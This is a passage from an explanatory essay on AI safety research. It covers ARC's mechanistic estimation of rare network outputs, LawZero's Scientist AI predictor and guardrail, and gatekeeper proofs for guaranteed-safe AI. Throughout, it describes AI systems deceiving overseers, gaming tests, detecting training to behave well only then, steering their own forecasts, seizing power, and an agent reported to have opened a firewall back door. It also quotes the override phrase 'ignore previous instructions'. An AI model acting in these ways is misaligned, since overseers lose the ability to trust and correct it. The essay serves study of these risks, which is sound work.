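- a₂ = ReLU(0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)
- y = ReLU(a₁ − a₂)

The task is to estimate the average of y. The number going into each of the first two units has mean 0 and variance 1, since 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. ReLU turns the negative half of the bell curve into zeros. Each unit's output then has a mean of 1/√(2π), about 0.40, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), about 0.34.

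The simplest method, mean propagation, tracks each unit's mean and one typical variance for the layer, and ignores correlations. It therefore gives a₁ − a₂ a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.34 + 0.34 = 0.68. If we treat this difference as another bell curve, the average of y is √0.68 × 0.40, or 0.33.

The right answer is 0.178. One cause of the error is that a₁ and a₂ both depend on x₁, so they tend to be large together and partly cancel in a₁ − a₂. Covariance propagation accounts for this. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, and for the numbers going into the two units it is 0.6. Each unit is on half the time, so it passes on about half of any small change, and the covariance of a₁ and a₂ is roughly 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15. The variance of a₁ − a₂ is then 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.38, and the estimate falls to √0.38 × 0.40, or 0.25.

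Most of the remaining error arises because the distribution of a₁ − a₂ isn't a bell curve. Both units are off for about 35% of inputs, and the difference is then exactly zero. Cumulants are numbers that describe a distribution. First-order cumulants are means, second-order ones are variances and covariances, and higher-order ones measure departures from a bell curve, for which they are all zero. Cumulant propagation tracks cumulants up to some order K. In this example, the third-order cumulant of a₁ − a₂ is zero by symmetry. Correcting for the fourth, and for the small error in the covariance, brings the estimate to 0.21.

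That is still not very good, but two units are a hard case. In a wide layer, each unit sums many small contributions, and such sums tend towards a bell curve, so the corrections are much smaller. However, wide layers have many more cumulants. A layer of 256 units has 256³, or about 17 million, third-order cumulants (fewer if one counts repeats once) and about 4 billion fourth-order ones.

### Beating sampling on random networks

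ARC published its main result so far in May 2026. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) applied cumulant propagation to plain layered networks (MLPs) with random weights, as networks have at the start of training, and inputs drawn from a normal distribution. They proved that, for a network with n units per layer, their best method reaches a squared error of about ε² in time proportional to n/ε². Sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², so the new method is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants.

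The proof holds the number of layers fixed and lets the width grow. It also assumes that the units apply polynomials, whereas the experiments used ReLU. The full factor of n requires an ε of about 1/n or less. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, the best versions matched sampling's error with less than a hundredth of the operations in some cases. With two hidden layers, the advantage was a factor of around 1,000. The team had to run each network on 17 billion samples to estimate the true averages precisely enough for the comparison.

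The general method dates from 2022. Two additions made it competitive. One calculates each unit's own variance more exactly, and the other keeps a single total from the next order of cumulants when K is odd. Without them, the error stopped shrinking as the networks got wider. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* attributes these discoveries to the goal of beating sampling, which is some evidence that the matching sampling principle is a useful target even though it isn't fully defined.

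For safety, the results on rare events matter most. Wu and colleagues changed the end of the network so that it output 1 if a certain number was above 3, and 0 otherwise. They then estimated how often it would output 1, using about as much computing as running the network 5,695 times. With that many runs, sampling is less accurate than guessing zero for events rarer than 1 in 5,695. The new method's typical error was under 30% for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000, and it beat every alternative they tried down to nearly 1 in 57 million.

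Depth is a weakness. Sampling is no less accurate for deep networks, but each layer adds to the error of cumulant propagation. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for L hidden layers the squared error is proportional to at most

(L/n)^K.

With 256 units per layer and K = 3, this is about 1 in 260,000 for 4 layers but only 1 in 512 for 32. In the tests with 8 layers, the method already did worse than sampling at K = 4. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* describes a public contest, with prize money, to find a better method for the same kind of network. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026), the networks went from 8 layers to 32 in June, and the prizes total more than $150,000.

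The comparisons also count arithmetic operations rather than running time. ARC's programs often run slower than sampling because nobody has tuned them for the hardware. ARC expects that more engineering would fix this.

### Training on an estimate

A rare dangerous event may never occur during an ordinary training run, in which case the loss doesn't penalise it. A mechanistic estimate could include the event anyway. Gradient descent can also optimise the estimate directly, because one can calculate how a small change in each weight would affect it. ARC calls this mechanistic training and hopes it would catch a deceptive model during training, even if the model behaved perfectly on every training example.

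In a first attempt, Wu and colleagues trained a small network, 8 units wide, to imitate a random one 16 units wide, using only estimates calculated from the two sets of weights. The small network learned, though slightly less efficiently than with ordinary training. The researchers suggest that this may be because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and a network's weights become less random as it learns.

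### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on random networks because their high-order cumulants are small enough to ignore, but training can make some of them large. Suppose three units each output +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the third always outputs the product of the other two. Any two of them are independent, so every covariance between them is zero, and covariance propagation would treat all three as independent. But the product of all three is always +1, so their third-order cumulant is 1, the highest possible value. A network could easily learn a unit like the third, since its output is +1 when the other two match and −1 when they differ.

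An estimator can't track every combination of units, because a layer of 10,000 units has about 170 billion groups of three and 400 trillion groups of four. ARC proposes giving the estimator "advice", the π of the formula, about which combinations matter. Another algorithm would update the advice after every step of gradient descent. ARC compares this to a proof by induction, in which random networks are the base case and the update is the inductive step. It expects the inductive step to be much harder than the base case.

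Nobody knows what form the advice should take. One suggestion is a recipe for generating weights, chosen so that the trained weights look like a random draw from it. An estimator for random networks could then work with the recipe, though ARC doesn't think this suggestion is quite right as it stands. Winer discusses AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned board games by playing against itself. In principle a short program describes it completely, since the rules, the learning algorithm and the random numbers determine every weight. But running that program means repeating all of the training. Winer suggests that useful advice might be a series of programs, each longer than the last but faster to run.

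ARC wants to collect the advice during training partly because of cryptography. Most cryptographers believe that a programmer can scramble any program so well that nobody can efficiently learn more from its code than from its outputs. If a network's workings could be hidden in its weights in the same way, as the undetectable planted flaws are, studying the finished network would be hopeless. ARC therefore has a stronger version of its principle, in which an explaining algorithm runs alongside training and takes at most about as long. This would roughly double the cost of training, which ARC considers a small price for avoiding a catastrophe. A regulator or customer who received only the finished weights might then be unable to make the estimate.

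ARC has made modest progress on trained networks. In 2025 it studied networks with a single, very wide hidden layer, in which training changes only the weights after that layer. It found a way to record the information needed for an estimate as advice, but hadn't finished an efficient method for turning the advice into the estimate. In June 2026 Winer wrote that for problems of finding and using structure, ARC did not have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand". He added that continued failure on toy examples would be a huge red flag.

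ARC has also released AlgZoo, a set of tiny networks that have learned simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. 4o4-ai's *algzoo uninterpreted models with fewer than 1 500 parameters* reports that the networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights, and that the largest ARC more or less fully understands has 32. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, Christiano wrote that explaining these models would be a huge milestone. One commenter replied that he had already calculated the exact accuracy of a 432-weight AlgZoo model from its weights, but he was keeping the code private.

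*Para-Gaussian Approximations of Random Deep Neural Networks*, from October 2026, gives exact formulas for the higher cumulants of random networks. Claude Opus 5.5 proved one of the theorems, and its proof is shorter than the human one. The formulas describe averages over all possible random weights, whereas ARC has to answer questions about one particular network. They also don't cover training.

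### Real prompts and a definition of catastrophe

Even a perfect estimator for trained networks would need a description of the inputs. ARC's experiments draw inputs from a bell curve, but nobody can write down a formula for what people ask a chatbot. Winer accepts that developers have to learn that description from examples. Training may have shaped the model to fool its overseers, but he argues that learning from examples is safe for inputs such as homework questions, because nothing has shaped them that way unless someone has tampered with the data. So developers could learn about the inputs by sampling and still analyse the model mechanistically.

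He gives a simple case in which the inputs follow a bell curve with a known variance but an unknown mean. One way to estimate the network's average output is to run every example through the network and average the results. A more accurate way is to estimate the mean from the examples, then calculate the network's average output over the resulting curve. ARC has spent little time on realistic versions of this problem.

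The plan also needs a mathematical definition of good and catastrophic outcomes, which Winer calls the most neglected part of ARC's work. An AI could make the world look good to its user instead of making it good, for instance by tampering with cameras. ARC hopes eventually to detect this by checking whether a good-looking result came about through the usual mechanism. Winer writes that he can't begin to say how this would work, and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

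### Christiano's two bets

Christiano thinks ARC's success depends mainly on two assumptions. The first, on which he and Worden disagree, is that every surprising result of a computation has a good explanation. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the result. People both found and explained surprising results in mathematics by hand, so if gradient descent can find far more complicated behaviour, perhaps it can find the explanations too. He thinks this is less than 50% likely.

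The second bet is at least as doubtful. Small networks had learned modular addition years before researchers agreed on how they did it. Christiano could answer that those researchers worked by hand and wanted explanations that people could read. But nobody has yet set up an automatic search for explanations that people don't need to be able to read, so there is no record of success to extrapolate from.

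He estimates a 20–30% chance that existing methods for aligning and controlling AI will stop working before AI is broadly superhuman, however well developers apply them. ARC's work is meant as a backup for that case. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals, which are to explain trained models automatically and efficiently, to do this with real-world data, and to answer questions that sampling can't. He thinks ARC's work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover by a couple of percent in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%, which is a small reduction, though few research groups could claim a larger one.

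He also sees a significant chance that, if ARC is going to fail, it will find out within 6 to 12 months of his post, or by August 2027. A failure would teach other researchers more than MIRI's did, because ARC publishes its methods and has a clear standard to measure them against.

One commenter on *Returning to ARC* wrote that the plan sounded like a bet on P = NP. The reply was that the plan might well fail but had little to do with P = NP, which seems right. If a logic puzzle with 100 variables has exactly one solution, a random guess has about a 10⁻³⁰ chance of solving it. Sampling would give an estimate of zero, and an estimator that only has to match sampling may do the same. So the principle doesn't imply a fast way to solve hard puzzles. ARC does hope to do much better than sampling on trained networks, but only where training has left structure to use.

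Another asked what a chess program's explanation would look like if no person could read it. Christiano answered that it would never yield a statement like "the model isn't trying to win", but that it would give a lower estimate of the model's probability of winning in games where it wasn't trying. Developers could likewise ask how likely it is that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong, and that probability should jump when a model starts to seize power. This fails if the model could hide its actions from the investigators too. Christiano thinks developers could partly get around that by asking about an investigation at the most revealing moment, with all the AI systems shut down, but he calls this far from bulletproof.

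A third commenter asked why a model that learns to game behavioural tests wouldn't learn to game the explanations as well. The reply was that a model can control how it behaves in training, but a mechanistic loss would also penalise it for what its way of thinking would lead to in other situations. This works only if the estimator stays accurate when a model is under pressure to fool it, which ARC still has to show. Others asked whether the method would work for AI systems that keep learning after release, and pointed out that short explanations of how a network thinks might help people build more powerful networks. Soares had the same worry about MIRI's research.

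The leading AI companies have been moving away from goals this ambitious. Google DeepMind's interpretability team explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* in December 2025 that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks in favour of more immediately useful work. Lindsey (2026) announced a similar change at Anthropic in *Interpretability team priorities update* on 3 December 2026. Anthropic's team had long aimed to understand networks completely, but now concentrates on research that could help within 18 months, such as monitoring models for bad intentions that they don't put into words. Its reasons are mostly about urgency, including recent incidents in which Anthropic's models attacked real computer systems, and neither company's change shows that full explanations are impossible.

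In November, Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) that without a slowdown there was about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year. If he is right, AI could overtake ARC's researchers only a few months after they learn whether their approach works.

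## Scientist AI and a predictor designed to have no goals

ARC worries about models that behave well in training while pursuing their own aims. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, wants to train networks that never acquire such aims. In June 2025 he launched LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build a system he calls Scientist AI. The system still uses a neural network, but with different training data and a different training objective, and ordinary code around the network filters its output.

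Today's language models first learn to imitate text written by people, who have goals, and then get rewards for answers that people like. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) argues that both stages can produce "implicit agency", meaning goal-directed behaviour that nobody specified. LawZero's *Goals Without Authors* cites a report by Alibaba researchers, who found that one of the company's AI agents had connected to an outside address and in effect opened a back door in the company's firewall.

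The core of Scientist AI is a network called the Predictor, which only estimates the probability that a statement is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor takes the input "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and outputs 0.05.

### Separating claims from facts

The first step, contextualization, rewrites the training text as two kinds of record. Direct measurements, program outputs and proved theorems become factual statements. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records what a source said and when. For example, the false claim "the Earth is flat" becomes "the Flat Earth Society said in 2025 that the Earth is flat", which can be true.

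In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) imagine an internet flooded with posts saying the Earth is flat. A model trained to continue text would learn to repeat the claim. A predictor trained on rewritten versions of the posts should mainly learn about the people who write them.

Bayes' rule shows why. For a claim x, each new record changes the odds as follows:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the record if x is true) / (chance of the record if x is false)

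Suppose x is "this drug works", with an initial probability of 20%, or odds of 0.25. An advertiser would say the drug works with a probability of 95% if it does and 90% if it doesn't. One advertisement therefore multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, and raises the probability only to 21%. A careful trial might report success with a probability of 80% if the drug works and 5% if it doesn't, so a reported success multiplies the original odds by 16 and raises the probability to 80%. A model trained on a hundred such advertisements to predict the next word would almost certainly continue "this drug..." with "works".

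The rewriting doesn't guarantee a good answer, though. If the Predictor treated a hundred advertisements as independent evidence, they would multiply the odds by about 223 and raise the probability to 98%. But if they all copy one press release, they should count as one piece of evidence. The Predictor has to learn facts like this about its sources, which the labels make possible but don't guarantee.

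Nobody has published a finished method for the rewriting either. Bengio and colleagues say what the rewriting must achieve but don't provide an algorithm. In doubtful cases, their rule is to record a claim rather than a fact.

### Training towards a posterior

The Predictor's target is a Bayesian posterior, the set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would reach by applying Bayes' rule to all the data:

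P_n(y | x) = P₀(y | x, D_n)

Here y is the statement in question, x is the context, and D_n is the list of n records. P₀ is the prior, the set of probabilities before any data, and it should favour simple causal explanations. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so the network approximates it. The paper requires a training loss that is zero for the posterior and positive for every other predictor.

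Most records are claims, so the data rarely show directly whether something is true. Training therefore uses a second component, the Explainer. Whenever a record shows that somebody claimed x, the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations, and the Predictor must give it a probability. Training then adjusts these probabilities according to how well they help explain the records.

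The Explainer can also help answer questions in steps that a person can read. If the question is whether a bridge will hold, the Explainer might suggest the statement "the steel is corroded". If the Predictor gives corrosion a probability of 10%, and the bridge a 60% chance of holding with corrosion and 99% without, the overall probability that the bridge holds is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.99, or about 95%.

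The predictor might learn to treat "x is true" as meaning "a well-informed person would say x", especially on subjects such as people's intentions, where no direct measurements can correct the error. Bengio and colleagues reply that a wrong meaning would eventually conflict with some of the paraphrases, contradictions and measurements in the data, but they treat this as an assumption that experiments should test. They also accept that the network might contain knowledge that it never expresses in words, so they have only partly solved the problem ARC posed in 2021 of how to extract a model's knowledge.

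### The guardrail

Separate code, called the Scaffold, determines whether to release an answer. People specify a harmful event H, and the Scaffold gets two probabilities of H from the Predictor, one if the answer is released and one if it is withheld. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of H by a threshold α or more.

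In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that the steps would work and a 30% chance that telling the user so would cause harm. If the chance of harm would otherwise be 1%, releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm from −4.6 to −0.8. With a threshold of, say, 0.1, the Scaffold returns "noprediction".

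This rule assumes that declining to answer is the cautious choice. That is reasonable for a question about toxins, but a system that tells aircraft how to avoid each other has to give an answer. Bengio and colleagues say such cases need a separate analysis.

### Consequence-invariant training

A predictor can influence what it predicts. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game. Training could encourage similar behaviour if it scored each forecast by its squared error after the event. An honest forecast of an event with probability p has an expected squared error of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for an even chance but only 0.09 for a 90% chance. Training would therefore favour predictors whose answers made the world more predictable.

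Consequence-invariant training is meant to prevent this. Informally, nothing in training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens, or might happen, when people use its answers. This rules out rewarding it for pleasing users, or choosing between saved versions of the network by how well their forecasts turned out after release. The Predictor can still learn to forecast the effects of its answers. A later training run can include observations made after release, but only as ordinary records.

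The formal definition uses relabellings of the future. A relabelling σ swaps possible futures with each other but leaves the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such σ,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

A training process is consequence-invariant if relabelling two predictors in the same way doesn't change the probability that it turns one into the other. For example, if it has a 10% chance of turning predictor A into predictor B, it must also have a 10% chance of turning the relabelled A into the relabelled B.

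In one of the paper's examples, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The number responds to the forecast, so any forecast between 25% and 75% for "up" comes true. A predictor with the goal of moving the number to 5 could forecast 75% whenever it was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above. But up and down are mirror images, so an invariant predictor that forecasts 75% at −3 must forecast 25% at 3. The forecast at 3 would push the number away from 5, so the predictor can't steer towards 5 from every position.

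The predictor could still steer towards 0, which is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues point out this limitation and add that the protection depends on how many such symmetries exist, which they don't analyse. This matters for real harms because it is hard to think of an equally likely mirror image of an AI copying itself to an outside server. They also note that the formal condition is difficult to check from a system's behaviour. In practice, the protection relies mostly on the informal rule.

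### The safety theorem

The main theorem (Theorem 5.26) bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. It uses these terms:

- **Dangerous:** using the predictor behind its guardrail raises the log-odds of H by more than a limit A_safe, compared with never answering. The posterior P_n is the judge of how likely H is.
- **Loss band:** all predictors with roughly the same training loss.
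- **R_shell:** the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any loss band when the network's weights are still random.
- **C_bad:** the largest factor by which training increases that fraction within a band.

At every step of training,

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

If at most one in a billion random predictors in each band is dangerous, and training multiplies that fraction by at most 1,000, then at most one in a million in each band is dangerous after training. The overall fraction is also at most one in a million, however training spreads the predictors across the bands, because it is a weighted average of the fractions in each band.

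The theorem is correct, but it is only a small part of the argument for safety. It assumes that C_bad is finite, which allows a factor of a billion. With that factor, the theorem in this example would guarantee only that the probability is at most 1. The case for safety depends on both numbers being small, for which the paper gives informal arguments.

The argument about R_shell is that serious harm takes many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine the Predictor as a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that could gradually harm 100 healthy users. The guardrail might have to approve 100 bad replies for each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of predictors made each error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all of them would be

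0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000).

They call the 1% illustrative and say that the theorem doesn't assume independence, but the example depends heavily on it. The same weights produce all of a network's answers, so one wrong belief, such as "flattery never hurts anyone", could cause most of the 10,000 errors together. If 1% of predictors had that belief, the fraction of dangerous ones could be close to 1%.

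An appendix makes the argument geometrically, representing a predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If there are 1,000 dimensions, 10 of them matter for H, and the arrow is equally likely to point in any direction, then those 10 account for 1% of its squared length on average. By the paper's formula, the chance that they account for 10% or more is below 10⁻³¹. According to the appendix, such a large share may not be rare if the harmful directions are ones in which predictors with the same loss vary a lot. Nobody knows whether they are, because that depends on the network and the harm.

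The theorem also differs from the proof of seL4 and the proofs about collision-avoidance networks because it is about the chance that training goes well, and proves nothing about the particular network that training produces. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Bengio co-authored, does call for proofs about the finished system.

### What the theorem leaves out

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes its result as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The theorem covers only harm from the Predictor's own misalignment, not harm from people misusing accurate answers or from isolated mistakes caused by too little data or computing.

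The theorem also doesn't cover a poor posterior. If the data contain no sign that a new chemical is poisonous, the posterior will assign it a fairly low probability of harm, and so will a perfect Predictor. The theorem would count that Predictor as safe, because it measures safety against that same posterior. The same problem arises if someone chooses the prior or the data to steer the answers.

Even a perfect posterior might not make the whole system safe, because the guardrail judges one answer at a time and many small risks can add up. If each of 1,000 answers multiplied the odds of a disaster by 1.01, together they would multiply the odds by about 21,000, raising a one-in-a-million risk to about 2%. Bengio and colleagues therefore also have to assume that the posterior's guarded answers are safe as a whole. They suggest dividing a total risk budget among the answers, but leave the details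 for later.

People must also choose H. According to the paper, defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself. The definition here can be less exact, because nothing trains the Predictor to avoid H. But the guardrail can't block harms that nobody thought to include.

### Whether rare predictors stay rare

The most important objection is that training might favour dangerous predictors even though nobody intends it to. Networks that can write working code are also extremely rare among random networks, yet training routinely finds them. Bengio and colleagues would answer that the loss rewards the abilities behind good code, while nothing in their training rewards harm. Training could increase the fraction of predictors that are dangerous only through an accidental link between danger and something training does respond to.

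This link may not be accidental. In the comments on *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist*, one reader argues that the usual way to build a predictor is just to fit a model to past observations. The counterargument there is that the best-fitting model may well be a consequentialist, a system that picks its outputs for their effects, because such systems are more general than collections of rules of thumb.

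The paper responds that the perfect predictor, the posterior itself, has no such preferences. An imperfect predictor with a hidden goal would have to depart from the posterior on many safety questions, which would increase its loss. The paper also requires training to give safety questions a minimum share of the weight. But a network could keep the increase in loss small by giving wrong answers only in the few situations where they would serve its goal. Such networks can have a very low loss, so the paper's argument depends on their being rare among networks with that loss, which is the claim in dispute.

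It would be difficult to measure how rare dangerous predictors are among those that predict well. Researchers can't do it by generating random networks and testing them, because a random network has practically no chance of predicting well. Bengio and colleagues propose training many predictors and searching for dangerous ones with similar losses. Finding many would refute the claim that they are rare, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because tests can miss rare failures.

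In 2026, LawZero researchers published an experiment relevant to a related question, whether a network could detect when it is in training. According to LawZero's *Research* page, they tested ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion weights, from the Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. While a model processed a chosen sentence, they either switched off some of its internal signals, which imitates a training technique called dropout, or added random noise to the signals. Then they asked the model which sentence it had been processing when they disturbed its signals. All the models could identify the sentence easily, often with perfect accuracy. Given examples, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. Qwen3-32B could do so to some extent without examples, and did better when the disturbance was stronger.

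The researchers suggest that models might use traces of dropout to recognise training. A network with a hidden goal could then behave well only during training. The experiment makes that worry somewhat more concrete, but it doesn't test the Predictor, and the July paper on the safety theorem reports no experiments.

For readers who doubt that C_bad is small, Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result. With enough computing, the Predictor approaches the posterior, so if the posterior's guarded answers are safe as a whole, the Predictor's eventually will be too. This result does not depend on what training favours along the way. But like the guarantees for logical inductors, it covers only what happens eventually and does not establish how much computing would be enough.

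### Forecasts that change their own outcome

Another objection is that some questions have no single right answer. Suppose a public forecast of 50% or more for a run on a bank would frighten customers, so that the chance of a run became 90%. With a lower forecast, it would be 2%. Then 2% and 90% would both come true. In general, a released forecast q is consistent if

q = Q(y | x, do(answer = q)),

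where "do" means that the Scaffold sets the answer to q, and the Predictor estimates what follows.

Sometimes no forecast is consistent with its own effects. If a forecast that put the chance of a traffic jam at 50% or more kept drivers at home and cut the chance to 10%, while a lower forecast left it at 60%, every forecast would be wrong.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the Predictor's task is still well defined, because each question specifies which forecast the Scaffold releases. For example, "How likely is a run if we say 2%?" has one answer. The Scaffold then chooses among the consistent forecasts by a written rule, such as picking the one with the least risk of harm. If no forecast is consistent, it picks one that is close to consistent, which would be just under 50% in the traffic jam example.

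This solves the logical problem and puts the choice in code that people can inspect. It doesn't ensure that the Predictor answers such questions accurately, because the bank's customers see only one forecast and there are no data on how they would have reacted to a different one. Fornasiere and colleagues call answering these hypothetical questions accurately an open problem.

### From a predictor to an agent

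Customers mostly want AI that does things. In April 2026 Bengio told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that people could turn the Predictor into an agent by asking it how likely each possible action was to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal. He said the mathematics behind the Predictor's safety could also give such an agent the same kind of guarantee.

The July paper leaves the safety of agents built on the Predictor to future work. It also warns that training it on the results of its own actions would bring back the pressure the Predictor was designed to avoid. LawZero says it is now working on agents.

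An agent would also make the Predictor's accidental errors more dangerous. Suppose the Predictor wrongly rates one in 10,000 harmful actions as safe. Someone who asks about a single harmful action will probably get the right answer, but an agent that searches through a million harmful actions will find about a hundred that are rated safe. The theorem doesn't cover such errors, and a search would select them even if nobody intended it to.

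LawZero's first planned use raises the same difficulty. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero first wants to build a guardrail for existing models and may later build a completely new model. The guardrail would estimate whether another AI's action could cause harm and block it if the risk was too high. But an untrusted AI might look for actions that the guardrail misjudges, and the paper does not cover deliberate attacks on the Predictor. Contextualization should provide some resistance, according to the paper, because it would turn a message such as "ignore previous instructions" into a record that somebody wrote those words. That helps against crude tricks, but not against a harmful plan that looks harmless.

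The theorem might not apply to an early guardrail adapted from an existing language model, because its argument assumes a network that starts with random weights. According to the paper, the Predictor should not start from an existing model. Adapting one would be quicker and could show whether the method improves honesty, but the model would already have learned to imitate people.

Because it has no goals, a pure predictor also has no drive to find out which of two competing theories is right. If both fit all the data equally well, it averages their predictions, whereas a scientist would run an experiment to decide between them. The Scaffold can arrange searches and other uses of tools, but how much this would make up for the difference is unknown.

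### Whether it can arrive in time

Bengio thinks Scientist AI could use most of the techniques and data behind today's leading models, wouldn't have to cost more, and might be more capable. Wiblin doubted that it would be more capable, since companies would presumably invest in a method that made their models better. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that competition keeps the companies focused on small improvements to what they already do.

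At the time of the interview, LawZero had raised about $35 million, while a frontier-size model would cost billions. It has received more support since. LawZero (2026) announced in July that NVIDIA had donated computing to train and test core components at scale. In September, The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) reported C$300 million in funding from the governments of Canada and Germany, which is several times what LawZero had before but still far less than a frontier model would need.

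LawZero plans to show its first working products in 2027, starting with the guardrail, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). If superintelligence arrives as soon as Christiano thinks it might, a full replacement for today's models would probably come too late.

Bengio told Wiblin that he saw no better path, and that even a 1% chance of everyone dying was unacceptable to him. That is a good reason to fund the research, but it isn't evidence that the research will succeed. The guardrail has a better chance of being ready because it doesn't need a frontier-sized model or require a company to abandon its current methods. But it would have to judge the plans of systems that may be more capable than it is.

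## Safeguarded AI and proofs about a modelled world

LawZero's guardrail would have to judge whether another AI's plan is dangerous. A stricter approach would require the other AI to prove that its plan is safe. As with seL4, a simple program can check the proof, even though it could not have found the proof itself.

In 2024 Dalrymple and colleagues named this family of designs "guaranteed safe AI". The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) put £59 million behind a programme called Safeguarded AI to build a version of it, but the programme has since turned towards cybersecurity.

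### The gatekeeper

The framework combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. The world model describes what would happen after each possible output of the AI, and the specification defines which outcomes are acceptable. The verifier must show that the AI meets the specification in the modelled world, or prove an upper limit on the probability that it fails. With a world model, a proof can cover whether two aircraft stay apart as well as which way a network tells them to turn.

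Dalrymple and colleagues grade each part by how much safety it would provide if it worked. World models range from none, through black-box simulators, to models that experts have fully checked and models derived by proof from the laws of physics. Verifiers range from improvised tests to a proof short enough for people to read. For a strong guarantee, the verifier must at least establish how much it has left unchecked.

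A gatekeeper stands between an AI and whatever the AI controls. Steve Omohundro, who co-authored the framework, describes a simple form in which the AI can do any computation but must submit a proof with each solution. The gatekeeper checks the proof and blocks the solution if the proof fails. Nobody has to understand the network's weights, because the guarantee doesn't depend on how the network produced the solution.

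*Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the original plan for the ARIA programme, gave AI a larger role. Some frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, and others would search for proofs. Further training would turn a frontier model into a controller that is easier to verify.

This approach makes sense if the AI's surroundings are easier to describe than the AI itself. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to chess, whose rules are much simpler than a strategy for playing well.

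### A sound proof about the wrong tank

Suppose a neural network controls the temperature of a chemical tank. Let x be the number of degrees above or below the target, and suppose the chemicals are ruined if x goes beyond 1 in either direction. The world model is

x(t+1) = 0.8·x(t) + u(t).

Each minute, any difference from the target shrinks by a fifth on its own, and the network adds an adjustment u. The gatekeeper blocks any adjustment of more than 0.1 degrees, up or down.

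A barrier certificate for this system is the function B(x) = |x| − 0.5, which meets three conditions:

1. B is zero or less wherever the tank may start, which is anywhere within half a degree of the target.
2. B is above zero wherever the chemicals are ruined, since |x| is then more than 1.
3. If B is zero or less now, it will be zero or less a minute later, because |x| will be at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5.

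The tank's temperature therefore never gets more than half a degree from its target, however long the tank runs. The proof doesn't depend on how the network behaves, so even a network trying to ruin the chemicals would fail.

Now suppose the real tank has better insulation than the engineers thought, and the true coefficient is 0.95. The network outputs an adjustment of 0.1 every minute, which the gatekeeper allows. Starting from the target, x goes to 0.1, then 0.195, then 0.285. After 14 minutes it is 1.02 and the chemicals are ruined. If nobody intervenes, it will approach 2. The proof was sound and the gatekeeper worked as designed, but the world model used the wrong coefficient for this tank.

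### Building in doubt

One remedy is a more cautious model. The engineers could assume only that the coefficient is between 0.7 and 0.95, and look for a proof that covers the whole range. To keep the tank within 1 degree, 0.95 × 1 plus the largest adjustment must be no more than 1, so the gatekeeper can allow the network adjustments of only 0.05 degrees a minute. If the engineers were sure the coefficient was 0.8, it could allow 0.2, four times as much. If the coefficient might be as high as 1, no fixed limit above zero would work.

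In formal methods, a model like this is called a "sound overapproximation". It includes everything the real system might do, along with some things it never would.

The gatekeeper can also check for signs that the model is wrong. In the tank with the coefficient of 0.95, the model predicts a temperature difference of 0.40 at the fifth minute, and the actual difference is 0.45. A monitor that raises the alarm at errors above 0.05 would catch this nine minutes before the damage. A simple backup controller could then set the adjustment to zero, which is safe for any coefficient from 0 to 1, but not if the reaction produced its own heat and pushed the coefficient above 1. So the backup also needs a world model, though one that can make weaker assumptions.

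Shorter guarantees are also easier to trust. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that if the model has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step, a proof covering n steps should give us a confidence of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If a system takes one step a minute and ε, the maximum chance of failure per step, is one in a million, the guaranteed chance of staying safe is 99.9% over a day but 59% over a year. One proposal is to run the system for a fixed period, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

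### Biology, people and missing data

Critics doubt that anyone can write a good enough model of the things that matter most. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular tool for testing programs on random inputs, argued this in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024), and Andrew Dickson made a similar argument in an essay. Nora Ammann, who contributed to the 2024 framework and now directs ARIA's programme, answers both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

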